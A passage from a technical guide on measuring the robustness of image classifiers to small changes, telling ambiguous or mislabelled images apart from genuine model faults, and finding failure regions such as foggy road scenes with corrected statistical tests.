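Finding one radius for one MNIST network took about 12 verification runs and 3.5 hours of processor time on average. At that rate, all 2,301 pairs would take about 8,100 processor hours. By comparison, measuring neighbour accuracy with 50 altered versions takes 51 runs of the model.

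The method worked less well on harder images. Bosman and colleagues allowed an hour per run on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. For three CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, the verifier resolved none of its runs on 19% to 30% of the test images. For the two most accurate traffic-sign networks, about 85% of the images had at least one unresolved run between the largest distance proved safe and the smallest known to fail. Many of the distances proved safe were 0. Bosman and colleagues say they can't draw general conclusions from these profiles.

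When runs are unresolved, an engineer can plot one curve for the distances proved safe and another for the smallest distances at which a failure is known. The true curve lies between them. If the two are far apart, the profile may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's robustness.

More robust networks can be harder to verify. When Bosman and colleagues retrained some networks on attacked images, almost the whole profile moved towards larger radii, including the images that were already robust. But for one MNIST network, about 60 to 70 times as many runs timed out after retraining. The profiles of most retrained networks no longer fitted a log-normal distribution.

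Newer verifiers are faster. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool analyses similar images separately through the first layers of the network and then jointly through the rest. If the joint proof fails, the tool removes a suspect image and continues with the others. This cut the average time for a set of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from 13 hours to 5. However, the tool checks the whole set at one distance, so each run gives only one point on the cumulative curve.

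Verification is still slow for other kinds of change. *FocusBranch* (2026) checks whether altering a few pixels can change a network's answer. It verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidates, with limits of half an hour to an hour per problem. Its success rate fell from 99.8% with three altered pixels to 86.6% with five.

### Profiles from rotated and shifted images

Zhong and colleagues could measure far more images because they used neighbour accuracy. They trained three types of network on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In every dataset, most images had high neighbour accuracy but a substantial minority did not.

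On CIFAR-10, training and test images were almost equally likely to have robustness below 0.75, but 16% of training images and 20% of test images fell below 0.5. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, this 4-point difference is too large to be sampling error, but a comparison of 100 training images with 100 test images would almost certainly be too small to detect it. The training profile is therefore a good guide to the shape of the test profile, but it understates the share of very fragile images.

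The fragile images also had something in common inside the network. Zhong and colleagues took the output of the second-to-last layer as a list of features for each image, and defined the centre of a class as the median of its images' features. They then computed

ratio = (distance to the centre of the image's own class) ÷ (distance to the nearest other centre)

A ratio near 1 means the image lies about midway between two classes, which suggests it is close to the model boundary. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.80 for images below the 0.75 threshold and 0.56 for the others. The difference was statistically significant for all nine combinations of network and dataset.

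Fragile images lie near the boundary, and the ratio uses only the original image, without any altered versions. An engineer can therefore get a rough indication of fragility from one run of the model. Zhong and colleagues trained a detector on the same features. The ratio doesn't show why an image lies between two classes. The cause might be fog, an unusual object or a wrong label.

### Does fragility belong to the image or to the model?

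If the same images are fragile for every model, the cause is probably in the images or in the data the models share. If different images are fragile for each model, retraining or replacing the model may be enough to make its predictions on them robust.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that robustness seems to be an intrinsic property of the images. Neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between two networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. But some of this agreement would occur by chance because many images are easy. About 58% of CIFAR-10 test images score at least 0.75, so about a third would score that high on both networks even if the two networks' values were unrelated. For the other 40% of CIFAR-10 images, the choice of network changed neighbour accuracy by 0.2 or more.

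Bosman and colleagues found weaker agreement using rank correlation, which is 1 when two networks put the images in the same order of robustness and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images across all pairs of networks, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.82 for individual pairs. Networks of similar design tended to agree more. Agreement should be about as high on test images as on training images if fragility depended only on the image, so the drop suggests that some of the agreement comes from training on the same examples.

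*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* seems at first to contradict both studies. It reports on ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. At a distance of 0.007, the verifier proved an average of 54.3% of 100 test images safe, but this share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the ten networks. When the task was to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

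These figures describe how many images pass at one distance, not which ones. If one network's radii are all 20% larger than another's, the two networks rank the images identically by radius, but many more images may pass with the first network.

The MNIST profile is also very steep around the chosen distance. The average share of images proved safe fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a shift of 0.001 in every radius would change the share by about 30 points, roughly the standard deviation between seeds. Some of the variation may also come from the five-minute time limit, because a safe image doesn't count if verifying it takes too long.

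The authors also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, as expected if a seed raises or lowers the whole profile. It fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images, although a correlation based on ten networks is imprecise.

The evidence suggests that the image partly determines its place in the ranking, while the model strongly affects the size of the radius. An engineer should therefore recompute the profile after every retraining, even if only the seed has changed. Training several networks with different seeds also helps with debugging, because images that are fragile for all of them are better candidates to check for data problems or ambiguity.

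### Using fragile training images to choose a repair

Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, use the lower tail of the training profile to decide how to retrain a model. They make 50 noisy copies of each training image and score each copy:

- 0 if the model classifies the copy correctly
- otherwise, the probability that the model assigns to its wrong answer

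The image's score is the average over the 50 copies, and a higher score means the image is more fragile. Unlike neighbour accuracy, the score gives more weight to confident errors. An image with 20 wrong copies at a probability of 0.8 scores 0.32, while an image with 30 wrong copies at 0.4 scores 0.24. The noise is strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy to about 50%, so that it separates the images well.

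They then rank the images within each class and take the same number from the top of each list. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this gives 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. For ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, it gives 5,000 of about 120,000. Taking equal numbers prevents one class from filling the sample, but it also includes fairly robust images from strong classes. They call the result a validation dataset, although the model has already trained on these images.

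To find the kinds of damage that hurt the model most, Nuhu and colleagues next apply six attacks and the 15 ImageNet-C types of damage to the selected images. For each type of damage, they divide the model's average error over five severities by its error on undamaged test images. For one CIFAR-10 network, the types with the highest ratios in the noise, blur, weather and digital groups were Gaussian noise (12.5), glass blur (10.3), frost (6.8) and contrast changes (6.0). The ratio for fog was 3.3.

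Frost was the worst weather type for the six CIFAR networks, and snow was the worst for the two ImageNet-100 networks. A team whose vehicles drive in fog would have to include fog regardless of its ranking.

The selected images are harder than ordinary test images. Under frost, the CIFAR-10 network's error was below 30% on test images but above 40% on the selected ones. However, Nuhu and colleagues chose these images because noise causes the model to misclassify them, so noise is likely to appear especially harmful. Selecting images by their response to fog or blur might produce a different ranking.

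For the repair, they start from AugMix, an existing method that trains a model on mixtures of simple image changes. They add the worst type of damage from each group to the mixture and also train on attacked images. The quantity that training minimises is

error on the original + β × (difference between the predictions for the original and its AugMix version) + α × (error on the attacked version)

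where α and β set the weight of each part. The second part pushes the model to make similar predictions for damaged and undamaged versions of the same image.

Nuhu and colleagues also trained models with attacked images but without the targeted damage types, which shows how much the targeting adds. The table gives the average error over the 15 types of damage, on test images:

| Network and images | Standard training | AugMix | AugMix and attacks | AugMix, attacks and targeted damage |
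|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 27.5% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 35.3% | 35.9% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | 57.0% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| Swin V2 B, ImageNet-100 | 30.1% | 27.5% | 28.7% | 23.7% |

In all four rows, adding attacks alone made the average slightly worse than AugMix's, so the improvement comes from the targeted damage. The error on undamaged images hardly changed from standard training for WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18. It fell from 27.9% to 24.0% for WideResNet on CIFAR-100 but rose from 7.2% to 8.5% for Swin V2 B, a vision transformer.

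The 15 test types include the four that the models trained on, so part of the gain is on types they had already seen. Some of the gain carried over to other types. For one CIFAR-10 network, adding the targeted types reduced the error on all 15, including fog. Yin and colleagues had found that training on noise alone made fog accuracy worse. The results may differ because Nuhu and colleagues also trained on frost and contrast changes, and fog lowers contrast. On CIFAR-100, the same type of network got worse on motion blur and defocus blur, possibly because of the added glass blur.

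The improvement over plain AugMix was not statistically significant for two of the three CIFAR-100 networks or for either ImageNet-100 network. The experiments also include no comparison with damage types chosen at random or from ordinary validation images. The results therefore support training on harmful types of damage, but they don't show that an engineer needs fragile training images to find those types.

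Removing fragile images from the training set may not make a model more robust. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) trained networks on either 5,000 typical images or 5,000 that were mostly outliers. The networks trained on typical images were more robust to attacks but often less accurate than those trained mostly on outliers, and they were only about as robust as a network trained on all the data. If the outliers are the foggy scenes, removing them also removes the examples from which the model could learn to handle fog.

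### Can low robustness reveal wrong labels?

A wrong label could produce low robustness in two ways. Suppose a training image clearly shows a pedestrian but its label is "empty road". If the model predicts "pedestrian" for the original and all its altered versions, neighbour accuracy is 0 but prediction stability is 1. If the model has memorised the wrong label, it predicts "empty road" for the original but may switch to "pedestrian" after a small change. In both cases, the model assigns most of the altered versions to a single class other than the label, whereas it spreads the versions of a typical fragile image over several classes.

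This is a reason to inspect such images, but the evidence that inspecting them would find wrong labels is indirect. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses a short distance to the boundary to search for images that a model misclassifies with high confidence. The search targets model errors, but a wrong label also produces a confident disagreement between model and label, and someone has to look at the image to tell which is wrong.

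Other methods find wrong labels without measuring robustness. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) compares the correction that an image's label would cause in training with the correction a second network predicts. A large difference suggests a wrong label. In the hardest test, with 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong label produced a larger difference than a randomly chosen correct one 91.1% of the time. A search based on robustness would need a similar test, with wrong labels planted in the data, to show how well it works.

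Wrong labels affect Nuhu and colleagues' repair method because their score compares the model's predictions with the labels. If the model confidently predicts "pedestrian" for the mislabelled image, every noisy copy counts as a confident error and the image goes to the top of the list. An engineer should therefore check the labels of the highest-scoring images before using those images to choose a repair.

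## Is a fragile input ambiguous, or does the model handle it badly?

A correctly labeled image can have low robustness for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, so that a small change alters the correct answer or makes it impossible to determine. Or the image may be clear, but the model's decision boundary is too close to it. More training can move the boundary, but it can't help the model detect a pedestrian the camera failed to capture.

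The fog series shows why closeness to the model boundary isn't enough to determine whether an image is ambiguous or the model handles it badly. The image at step 4 was fragile because the model was about to change its answer, although people could still read it easily. People began to disagree at step 8, but the model had been wrong since step 5, and the ambiguous image may have been robust to small changes.

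Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain that for virtually any image a network classifies correctly, some change too small for people to notice will alter the network's answer. A short robustness radius therefore doesn't indicate that an image is ambiguous. Random noise usually has to be very strong to change these networks' answers, so an image that is misclassified under many random changes is more unusual. It could still be either ambiguous or badly handled by the model.

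### Correct or wrong, robust or fragile

| | Robust: the answer stays the same | Fragile: the answer often changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The model handles the image well. | The model boundary is close. The image may be ambiguous, or the boundary may be in the wrong place. |
| **Wrong** | The model repeats the same mistake on nearly every version. It may have a systematic fault, or the label may be wrong. | The image is just across the model boundary, and the model may get some versions right. |

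A search for fragile inputs will miss images on which the model is robust but wrong. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier astute at an image if it is both robust and correct there. A model that answers "empty road" for an image of a visible pedestrian and for all 50 altered versions is robust but not astute. Neighbour accuracy would expose the mistake, but prediction stability, which needs no labels, would not.

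Robustly wrong images may also be the more serious failures. As haze thickens over a pedestrian who is still visible, the image first approaches the model's decision boundary and becomes fragile. It then crosses the boundary and moves farther into the wrong side, where the answer is stable again. A list of fragile images can therefore contain the mild cases and omit the severe ones.

One remedy is to label a random sample of the images that look robust. If 1% of them are robustly wrong, an engineer has to label about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are robustly wrong, the engineer has to label about 3,000.

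### Do people disagree about the image?

The most direct test for ambiguity is to show the image to several people. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each into the ten classes, and excluded 14 who failed too many checks with obvious images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more often. This ambiguity is in the picture rather than the animal, since people might all agree on what a sharper photograph of the same animal shows.

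*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) turned these judgements into an uncertainty score for each image, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. Zhong and colleagues had found that 42% of the same test images were fragile under rotations and small shifts. Even if every image scoring 0.1 or more were fragile, at least 22% of all the images, over half of the fragile ones, would be fragile despite little human disagreement. Ambiguity in the original picture therefore explains less than half of the fragility in these models. People judged the images before any rotation, but a turn of up to 30 degrees rarely hides what an object is.

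That share will differ for other models. The same study found that as a classifier becomes more accurate, the images it still gets wrong are more ambiguous on average. More of a very good model's failures are therefore likely to be images that people also find hard.

Road images need a third answer besides yes and no. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, ask whether an object is a human being and let labellers reply that they can't tell. Their ambiguity score is

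ambiguity = 1 − (share who gave a definite answer) × 2 × |share of definite answers that are "yes" − ½|

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer, and 1 when the definite answers split evenly or nobody gives one. If 6 of 11 people say yes, 3 say no and 2 can't tell, it is 1 − 9/11 × 2 × (6/9 − 1/2), or about 0.73.

The test assumes that the labellers' answers represent what a competent person could see, and this can fail in several ways:

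- **The panel may be too small.** Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, collected at least 11 answers per object in four well-known datasets. If 80% of all people would say "pedestrian", there is still a 9% chance that 11 of them agree unanimously.
- **The question may suggest its own answer.** Penquitt and colleagues showed labellers a proposed class. For kitchen objects in the COCO dataset, the proposal raised that class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points. It had no such effect on the street scenes in KITTI, a driving dataset.
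- **People may disagree about the rules.** Under a common labelling rule, a person on a bicycle with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, and with both feet up is a rider. If a parked car hides the feet, labellers will disagree, although all of them see a person whom the car must not hit.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt et al., 2025) examined the KITTI pedestrians that labellers disagreed about most. The usual causes were distance, poor lighting and crowds in which people partly hid one another.

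The model's own probabilities can't replace a panel of human labellers for judging whether an input is ambiguous. Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers don't reproduce human uncertainty, even when their first choice matches people's. Penquitt and colleagues compared six detectors with human labellers on COCO objects that the detectors had located correctly. On a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the detectors were 0.26 to 0.63 from the labellers, while groups of labellers were only about 0.1 from one another.

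### How close is the nearest example of another class?

If a small change can turn one class into another, the dataset may contain nearly identical images with different labels. Yang and colleagues looked for such pairs in four datasets, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. The closest training images with different labels are 54 brightness levels apart in CIFAR-10 and 24 levels apart in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Researchers usually test changes of up to 8 levels on both datasets. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

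Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier then exists. The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an image is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

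The guarantee covers half the distance between the classes. This half-distance, r, is 27 levels for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which assumes the classes are separated, describes r as three to seven times the usual test distance. Those ratios come from the full distance, 2r, so the correct ratios for r are half as large. Even so, when a CIFAR-10 model fails after a change of 8 levels, no known image of another class is close enough to justify the failure.

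The argument is weaker outside these conditions. Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, and they point out that curated collections contain few dogs that look like cats. The distance measure also makes separation easy to achieve, because two images count as 54 levels apart even if only a single pixel differs by that much. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes how, even when classes are separated, an image can lie closer to an example of another class than to any other example of its own.

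The distance between classes is also a weak predictor of what training will achieve. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tried to use this distance to choose how much noise to add in training, but the most accurate CIFAR-10 model was trained with less than a fifth of the noise chosen this way.

Fog breaks the argument entirely, because it brings the classes together. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with grey:

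foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × grey

where t is the share of the contrast that survives. Suppose two photographs from the same spot differ only in that one has a pedestrian, whose dark coat differs from the wall behind by 120 levels. In light haze with t = 0.8, the photographs are 96 levels apart. In dense fog with t = 0.05, they are 6 levels apart. An image halfway between the foggy photographs is then only 3 levels from each, so no classifier can keep the right answer on both for every change of 3 levels. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured on clear images doesn't carry over to foggy ones.

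*OCCAM* (2024) found that classes are also separated when distance is measured between a network's features. But if the network doesn't register the pedestrian in fog, its features can't show how visible the pedestrian is.

### Excluding the places where the answer should change

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, use known images to estimate where the true boundary lies and ignore failures there. They start with many correctly classified images and give each a region of the same radius, measured by straight-line distance over all the pixel values. If the regions of two images with different labels overlap, they treat the correct answer in the overlap as uncertain. Their tool, MuL2, then repeats these steps:

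1. Choose one of the images and make a random altered version at the edge of its region, where failures are more common.
2. Run the model on the altered version.
3. If the answer has changed, check whether the version also lies in the region of an image with a different label.
4. Discard the failure if it does, and report it if it doesn't.

Downing and Bultan ran MuL2 for 20 minutes on each of three networks, with 1,000 starting images per network. It discarded 279 of 15,573 failures for one digit classifier, 342 of 12,098 for another, and 184 of 5,158 for a CIFAR-10 network. Checking for overlaps before running the model would have saved no time, because the check takes longer than running the network. In a longer test on Chinese street signs, using a network with 98% accuracy, MuL2 found 390 altered versions of an exclamation-mark warning sign that the network classified as a crosswalk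 sign.

The check catches few ambiguous versions, even where overlaps are large, because a random change to thousands of pixel values almost never points towards another particular image. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images are 4,000 apart and each has a radius of 3,500, the value that Downing and Bultan used. Their regions overlap, but a random step of 3,500 from one image typically ends about 5,300 from the other, outside its region (ignoring the adjustments that keep pixel values within range). These figures therefore don't show that at least 96% of the failures are the model's fault.

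The radius of 3,500 is also large, equivalent to changing every colour value in the image by about 63 levels out of 255. People might not recognise some of the resulting pictures, and Downing and Bultan checked the remaining failures only by showing a few examples. MuL2 can show that some failures are excusable, but a person still needs to look at each failure it reports.

### Do other models fail on the same image?

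When several models fail on the same image, their failure suggests that the image is ambiguous only if they make mistakes independently, and models trained on the same data rarely do. Five models trained without images of pedestrians in fog may all miss a pedestrian whom any driver would see. Shared failures are the weakest evidence of ambiguity when the networks differ only in their random seed, because they have the same training data and design.

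The cause can also be unclear when an image is difficult for several models. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker score an image by how much its pixels' influence on the model's answer varies during training. The scores were stable across networks with different random starts. But the high-scoring images included blurred pictures, partly hidden objects and unusual camera angles. When the researchers shuffled a fifth of the training labels, the mislabelled images also scored higher.

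*TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between two models to find images near the boundary without any labels. TwinFuzz is a fuzzing tool, so it generates large numbers of altered inputs to find failures. It starts with attacked images and runs each through a resistant model, trained partly on such images, and a vulnerable model. The attack has probably fooled the vulnerable model. If the resistant model gives the same answer, the attack has probably fooled it too, so TwinFuzz treats the image as close to the boundary. It keeps these images, except any that look too different from the original, and alters them further to make new training data for the resistant model.

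Dai and colleagues tested the agreement step by removing it. Across 11 combinations of model and dataset, removing it lowered the retrained models' average accuracy under the DeepFool attack from 65.8% to 46.9%. Under two other attacks, average accuracy fell from 66.3% to 55.0% and from 67.0% to 53.0%.

Agreement between the two models helps to choose training images, but the experiment doesn't show that those images are ambiguous. The models learn from largely the same pictures, so they may make the same mistakes. They may also agree because the attack failed on both and both are right. Dai and colleagues report no test in which people judged whether the selected images were ambiguous. If both models answered "empty road" for a pedestrian in light haze, TwinFuzz would keep the image, just as it would keep one taken in fog too dense for anyone to see through.

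### Did the change alter the correct answer?

A person can also look at the altered versions on which the model failed and discount those in which the added fog hides the pedestrian. The reviewer should see each altered version before the clear original, because someone who already knows where the pedestrian is will notice a shape in the fog that a driver would miss.

Nobody can inspect every version of every image, so Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set general limits instead. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images with eight types of change, including frost, blur and altered brightness. Hu and colleagues measured the size of each change as

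visual change = 1 − (estimated share of the visual information that survives)

and counted it as 0 if it was invisible or improved the picture. They then estimated how large a change could be before it affected people's answers. For frost, a model's accuracy should not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. A second requirement needs no correct labels and asks only that the model keep its original answers, with a limit of 0.91.

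These limits are stricter than the usual tests with tiny pixel changes, and they are justified by human performance. But they describe groups of images, and a single image can be an exception. A car that fills half the frame may stay visible after a change that completely hides a distant pedestrian, and one number for the whole image doesn't show which parts were affected. The eight types did not include fog, so a team that needs a limit for fog would have to run its own experiment, preferably with pedestrians at several distances.

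### Four road images

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an engineer applies all the tests to four images. She makes 50 altered versions of each by slightly varying its haze, brightness and position, asks 11 people whether they see a pedestrian, and runs five other models. The model under test answers "pedestrian" on all four originals.

| | Clear pedestrian | Pedestrian in dense fog | Mislabelled frame | Pedestrian in light haze |
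|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Empty road | Pedestrian |
| Neighbour accuracy | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Prediction stability | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| People: yes / no / can't tell | 11 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 4 | 11 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 1 / 0 |
| Ambiguity score | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Nearest image with another label | 120 levels | 6 levels | 10 levels | 96 levels |
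| Other models that answer "pedestrian" | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| What people see in the failed versions | No failures | Mostly grey | A pedestrian | A pedestrian |
| Diagnosis | No problem | Ambiguous image | Wrong label | Model fault |

Ranking these images by neighbour accuracy alone would put them in the wrong order of concern. The mislabelled frame has the lowest value, although the model's prediction is correct. The hazy and foggy images both fall well below the 0.75 threshold, and their robustness values don't show that people can read one but not the other.

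The distance test groups the mislabelled frame with the foggy one because the mislabelled frame's nearest neighbour has a different label. That neighbour is the next frame of the same video, recorded while the car stood still, and it is correctly labelled "pedestrian". Only people can tell this labelling error from a real closeness between classes, since they all see a pedestrian in the mislabelled frame but disagree about the foggy one.

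"Empty road" is a realistic wrong label, because labellers overlook objects far more often than they name them wrongly. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Penquitt and colleagues found 5,249 missing objects and only 85 with the wrong class. Finding such errors automatically is hard. The best method they tried takes the objects that a detector finds but that are missing from the labels, and ranks them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, 28% of its suggestions on Cityscapes were real label errors, and it found 44% of the errors. More elaborate methods, which had done well on planted errors, did worse on these real ones.

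Only the hazy image calls for a repair to the model. Four of the five other models recognise the pedestrian, so the image contains enough information. If all five had missed the pedestrian, the diagnosis would be the same because people can see the pedestrian, but the engineer would suspect the training data before the individual model. With slightly more haze, the model's prediction might become robustly wrong, and the image's prediction stability would rise from 0.28 to 1.

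### Ambiguous in the picture, dangerous on the road

The label "pedestrian" for the foggy image could come from the video, in which a person walks out of the fog two seconds later. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) is a dataset of 4,006 images, 1,000 of them foggy, whose labels draw on this kind of extra evidence. Annotators first labelled only the parts of each image they could identify beyond doubt. They then used the surrounding video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place to fill in or correct labels. The dataset marks the pixels whose labels changed as unreadable but keeps their true labels. The clear-weather photograph comes from a different drive, so it can show a kerb or a wall, but only the video can show a pedestrian who was there in the fog.

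Although the picture is ambiguous, a pedestrian is either on the road or not. The ambiguity may excuse a wrong label, but it doesn't make it safe for the car to drive on as if the road were empty. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times worse than braking unnecessarily, the car should brake even when there is only about a one in a thousand chance that someone is there. A useful model would flag when it can't interpret part of the scene, so that the vehicle can slow down or stop.

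The networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested were poor at matching their confidence to whether pixels were readable. On the score used, a network does better if it has low confidence on unreadable pixels and high confidence elsewhere. In fog, the DeepLabv3+ network scored 68.7 with confidence set to full everywhere and 66.4 with its own confidence values. With perfect knowledge of which pixels were unreadable, it would have scored 73.1. Versions of this network trained for each condition recognised people least well in fog, with a score of 53.5, compared with 67.4 at night, 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow.

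There is some evidence for deleting ambiguous images from training data, but doing so can also remove examples of difficult conditions. Schwirten and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector with and without the people whose ambiguity score was 0.65 or more. They used a model to estimate how labellers would have answered, and based the scores on those estimates. The detector trained without the ambiguous people raised fewer false alarms and did better on most of the test data. But it missed slightly more pedestrians, especially ones who were largely hidden, because many of the deleted examples were of hidden people. In a road dataset where fog causes much of the ambiguity, the same rule would delete the pedestrians in fog.

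Peterson and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to keep such images. The researchers trained classifiers on the full spread of human answers instead of a single label, so if people split 60 to 40 on an image, the model was trained to split its probability the same way. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar test set, and the models were much less confident when they were wrong. With this training, a model would give an uncertain prediction for the foggy pedestrian, which is more useful to the vehicle than a confident "empty road".

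## How do single fragile inputs reveal a failure region?

A list of fragile images helps with debugging when many of them share a condition that an engineer can name. A failure region is a describable group of inputs, such as foggy scenes, on which the model fails or is fragile far more often than on other inputs. Researchers also call these groups error slices, and they call the search for them slice discovery.

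If the images have metadata, such as the weather, time, place and camera, an engineer can group them by it and compare the share of fragile images in each group. Without metadata, she can cluster the fragile images by the features the model computes from them, then work out what the images in each cluster have in common. In both cases, removing ambiguous images first helps ensure that the groups reflect faults in the model.

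### Comparing groups with metadata

Suppose an engineer measures 10,000 validation frames from road videos and finds that 800 are fragile. Weather records show that 300 of the frames are foggy, and 96 of those are fragile.

| | Frames | Fragile | Share fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 300 | 96 | 32.0% |
| No fog | 9,700 | 704 | 7.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8.0% |

Foggy frames are more than four times as likely to be fragile as other frames (32% versus 7.3%). The standard error of the foggy rate is √(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 300) = 0.027, so the 95% interval is 0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.027, or about 27% to 37%, which is well above 7.3%.

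This formula assumes that the frames are independent, but neighbouring frames of a video are almost the same picture. Suppose the foggy frames come from ten drives of 30 frames each, and the correlation in fragility between frames from the same drive is 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 frames are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the interval widens to 18% to 46%, which still excludes 7.3%. If all 300 came from a single drive, though, the engineer couldn't separate the effect of fog from the effect of anything else unusual about that drive.

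Fog also accounts for only 96 of the 800 fragile frames, or 12%. Making the model as robust in fog as elsewhere would remove about 74 fragile frames, so the engineer should keep looking for other regions. Which region to repair first depends partly on how often the vehicle will encounter each condition.

A high rate in fog doesn't prove that fog is the cause. Suppose that one vehicle has an old camera and happens to drive mostly in a foggy valley. Splitting the same frames by camera might give this:

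| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88 of 200 fragile (44%) | 8 of 100 fragile (8%) |
| No fog | 215 of 500 fragile (43%) | 489 of 9,200 fragile (5%) |

Fog makes little difference among images from the same camera. The failure region is therefore images from the old camera, and collecting more foggy images would be the wrong fix.

### The danger of testing many groups

An engineer who tests enough groups will find some that look fragile by chance. If she tests 40 groups at the 5% level and none of them really differs, she should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent. Combining attributes makes this worse because it adds more groups to test. Nine yes-or-no attributes produce 162 groups of one or two attributes, and *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni,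 Rao and colleagues, 2025) searched that many in a synthetic test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard correction. The engineer computes a p-value for each of the m groups, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the group were no different from the rest. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

p-value number i ≤ (i ÷ m) × q

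She then reports all the groups up to that position. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the reported groups at or below q. With 40 groups and q = 0.10, if only one group stands out, it needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. The foggy group passes easily, since its rate is about 6 standard errors above the rest even after the correction for shared drives. A group with 6 fragile frames out of 30 has a p-value of about 0.03, which would be low enough if she were testing only that group but is too high here.

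The largest difference found in a search also tends to be an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) therefore split their examples into a discovery set, to search for groups, and a holdout set, to check them. They studied language models, but the method works for any model whose answers are right or wrong. In one audit, the largest gap in error rate was 67 percentage points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set.

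Their tool, JANUS, uses decoys to estimate the effect of chance. It shuffles an attribute's yes-or-no labels across the examples, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors, and records the gaps that remain. A real attribute's gap must exceed a threshold based on these decoys, and the same group must still do worse by at least 10 points in the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues tested this on data with shuffled errors, so any group reported was a false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reported at least one group in 5% to 7% of runs, and the holdout check reduced this to about 1.5%. With decoys, the rates were 10% to 23% before the check and 3% to 9% after it.

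A group that fails the check may still be a real failure region. With only 115 to 160 examples in total, JANUS confirmed real gaps of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations.

To confirm the foggy region, the engineer should set the definition of fog, the fragility threshold and the smallest difference that matters before looking at new data. She then needs foggy and clear frames from new drives, since other frames from the old drives would show the same scenes. If the true rate is 32%, she could estimate it to within about 9 percentage points from 100 independent foggy frames, enough to distinguish it from 7.3%.

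### Labelling conditions automatically

Many image collections have no weather labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues generate labels with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They list attributes based on the operational design domain, and CLIP assigns attributes from the list to each image or object. A search algorithm called SliceLine then looks for combinations of attributes that have high error rates and cover enough images or objects.

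Labelling mistakes usually make a failure region look milder than it is. Suppose that 70% of the frames that CLIP labels foggy really are, and 99% of those it labels fog-free really are. The engineer would then measure a fragile share of 24.6% in "fog" instead of 32%, and 7.5% elsewhere. If u and v are the two accuracies and a and b the two measured shares, the corrected share is

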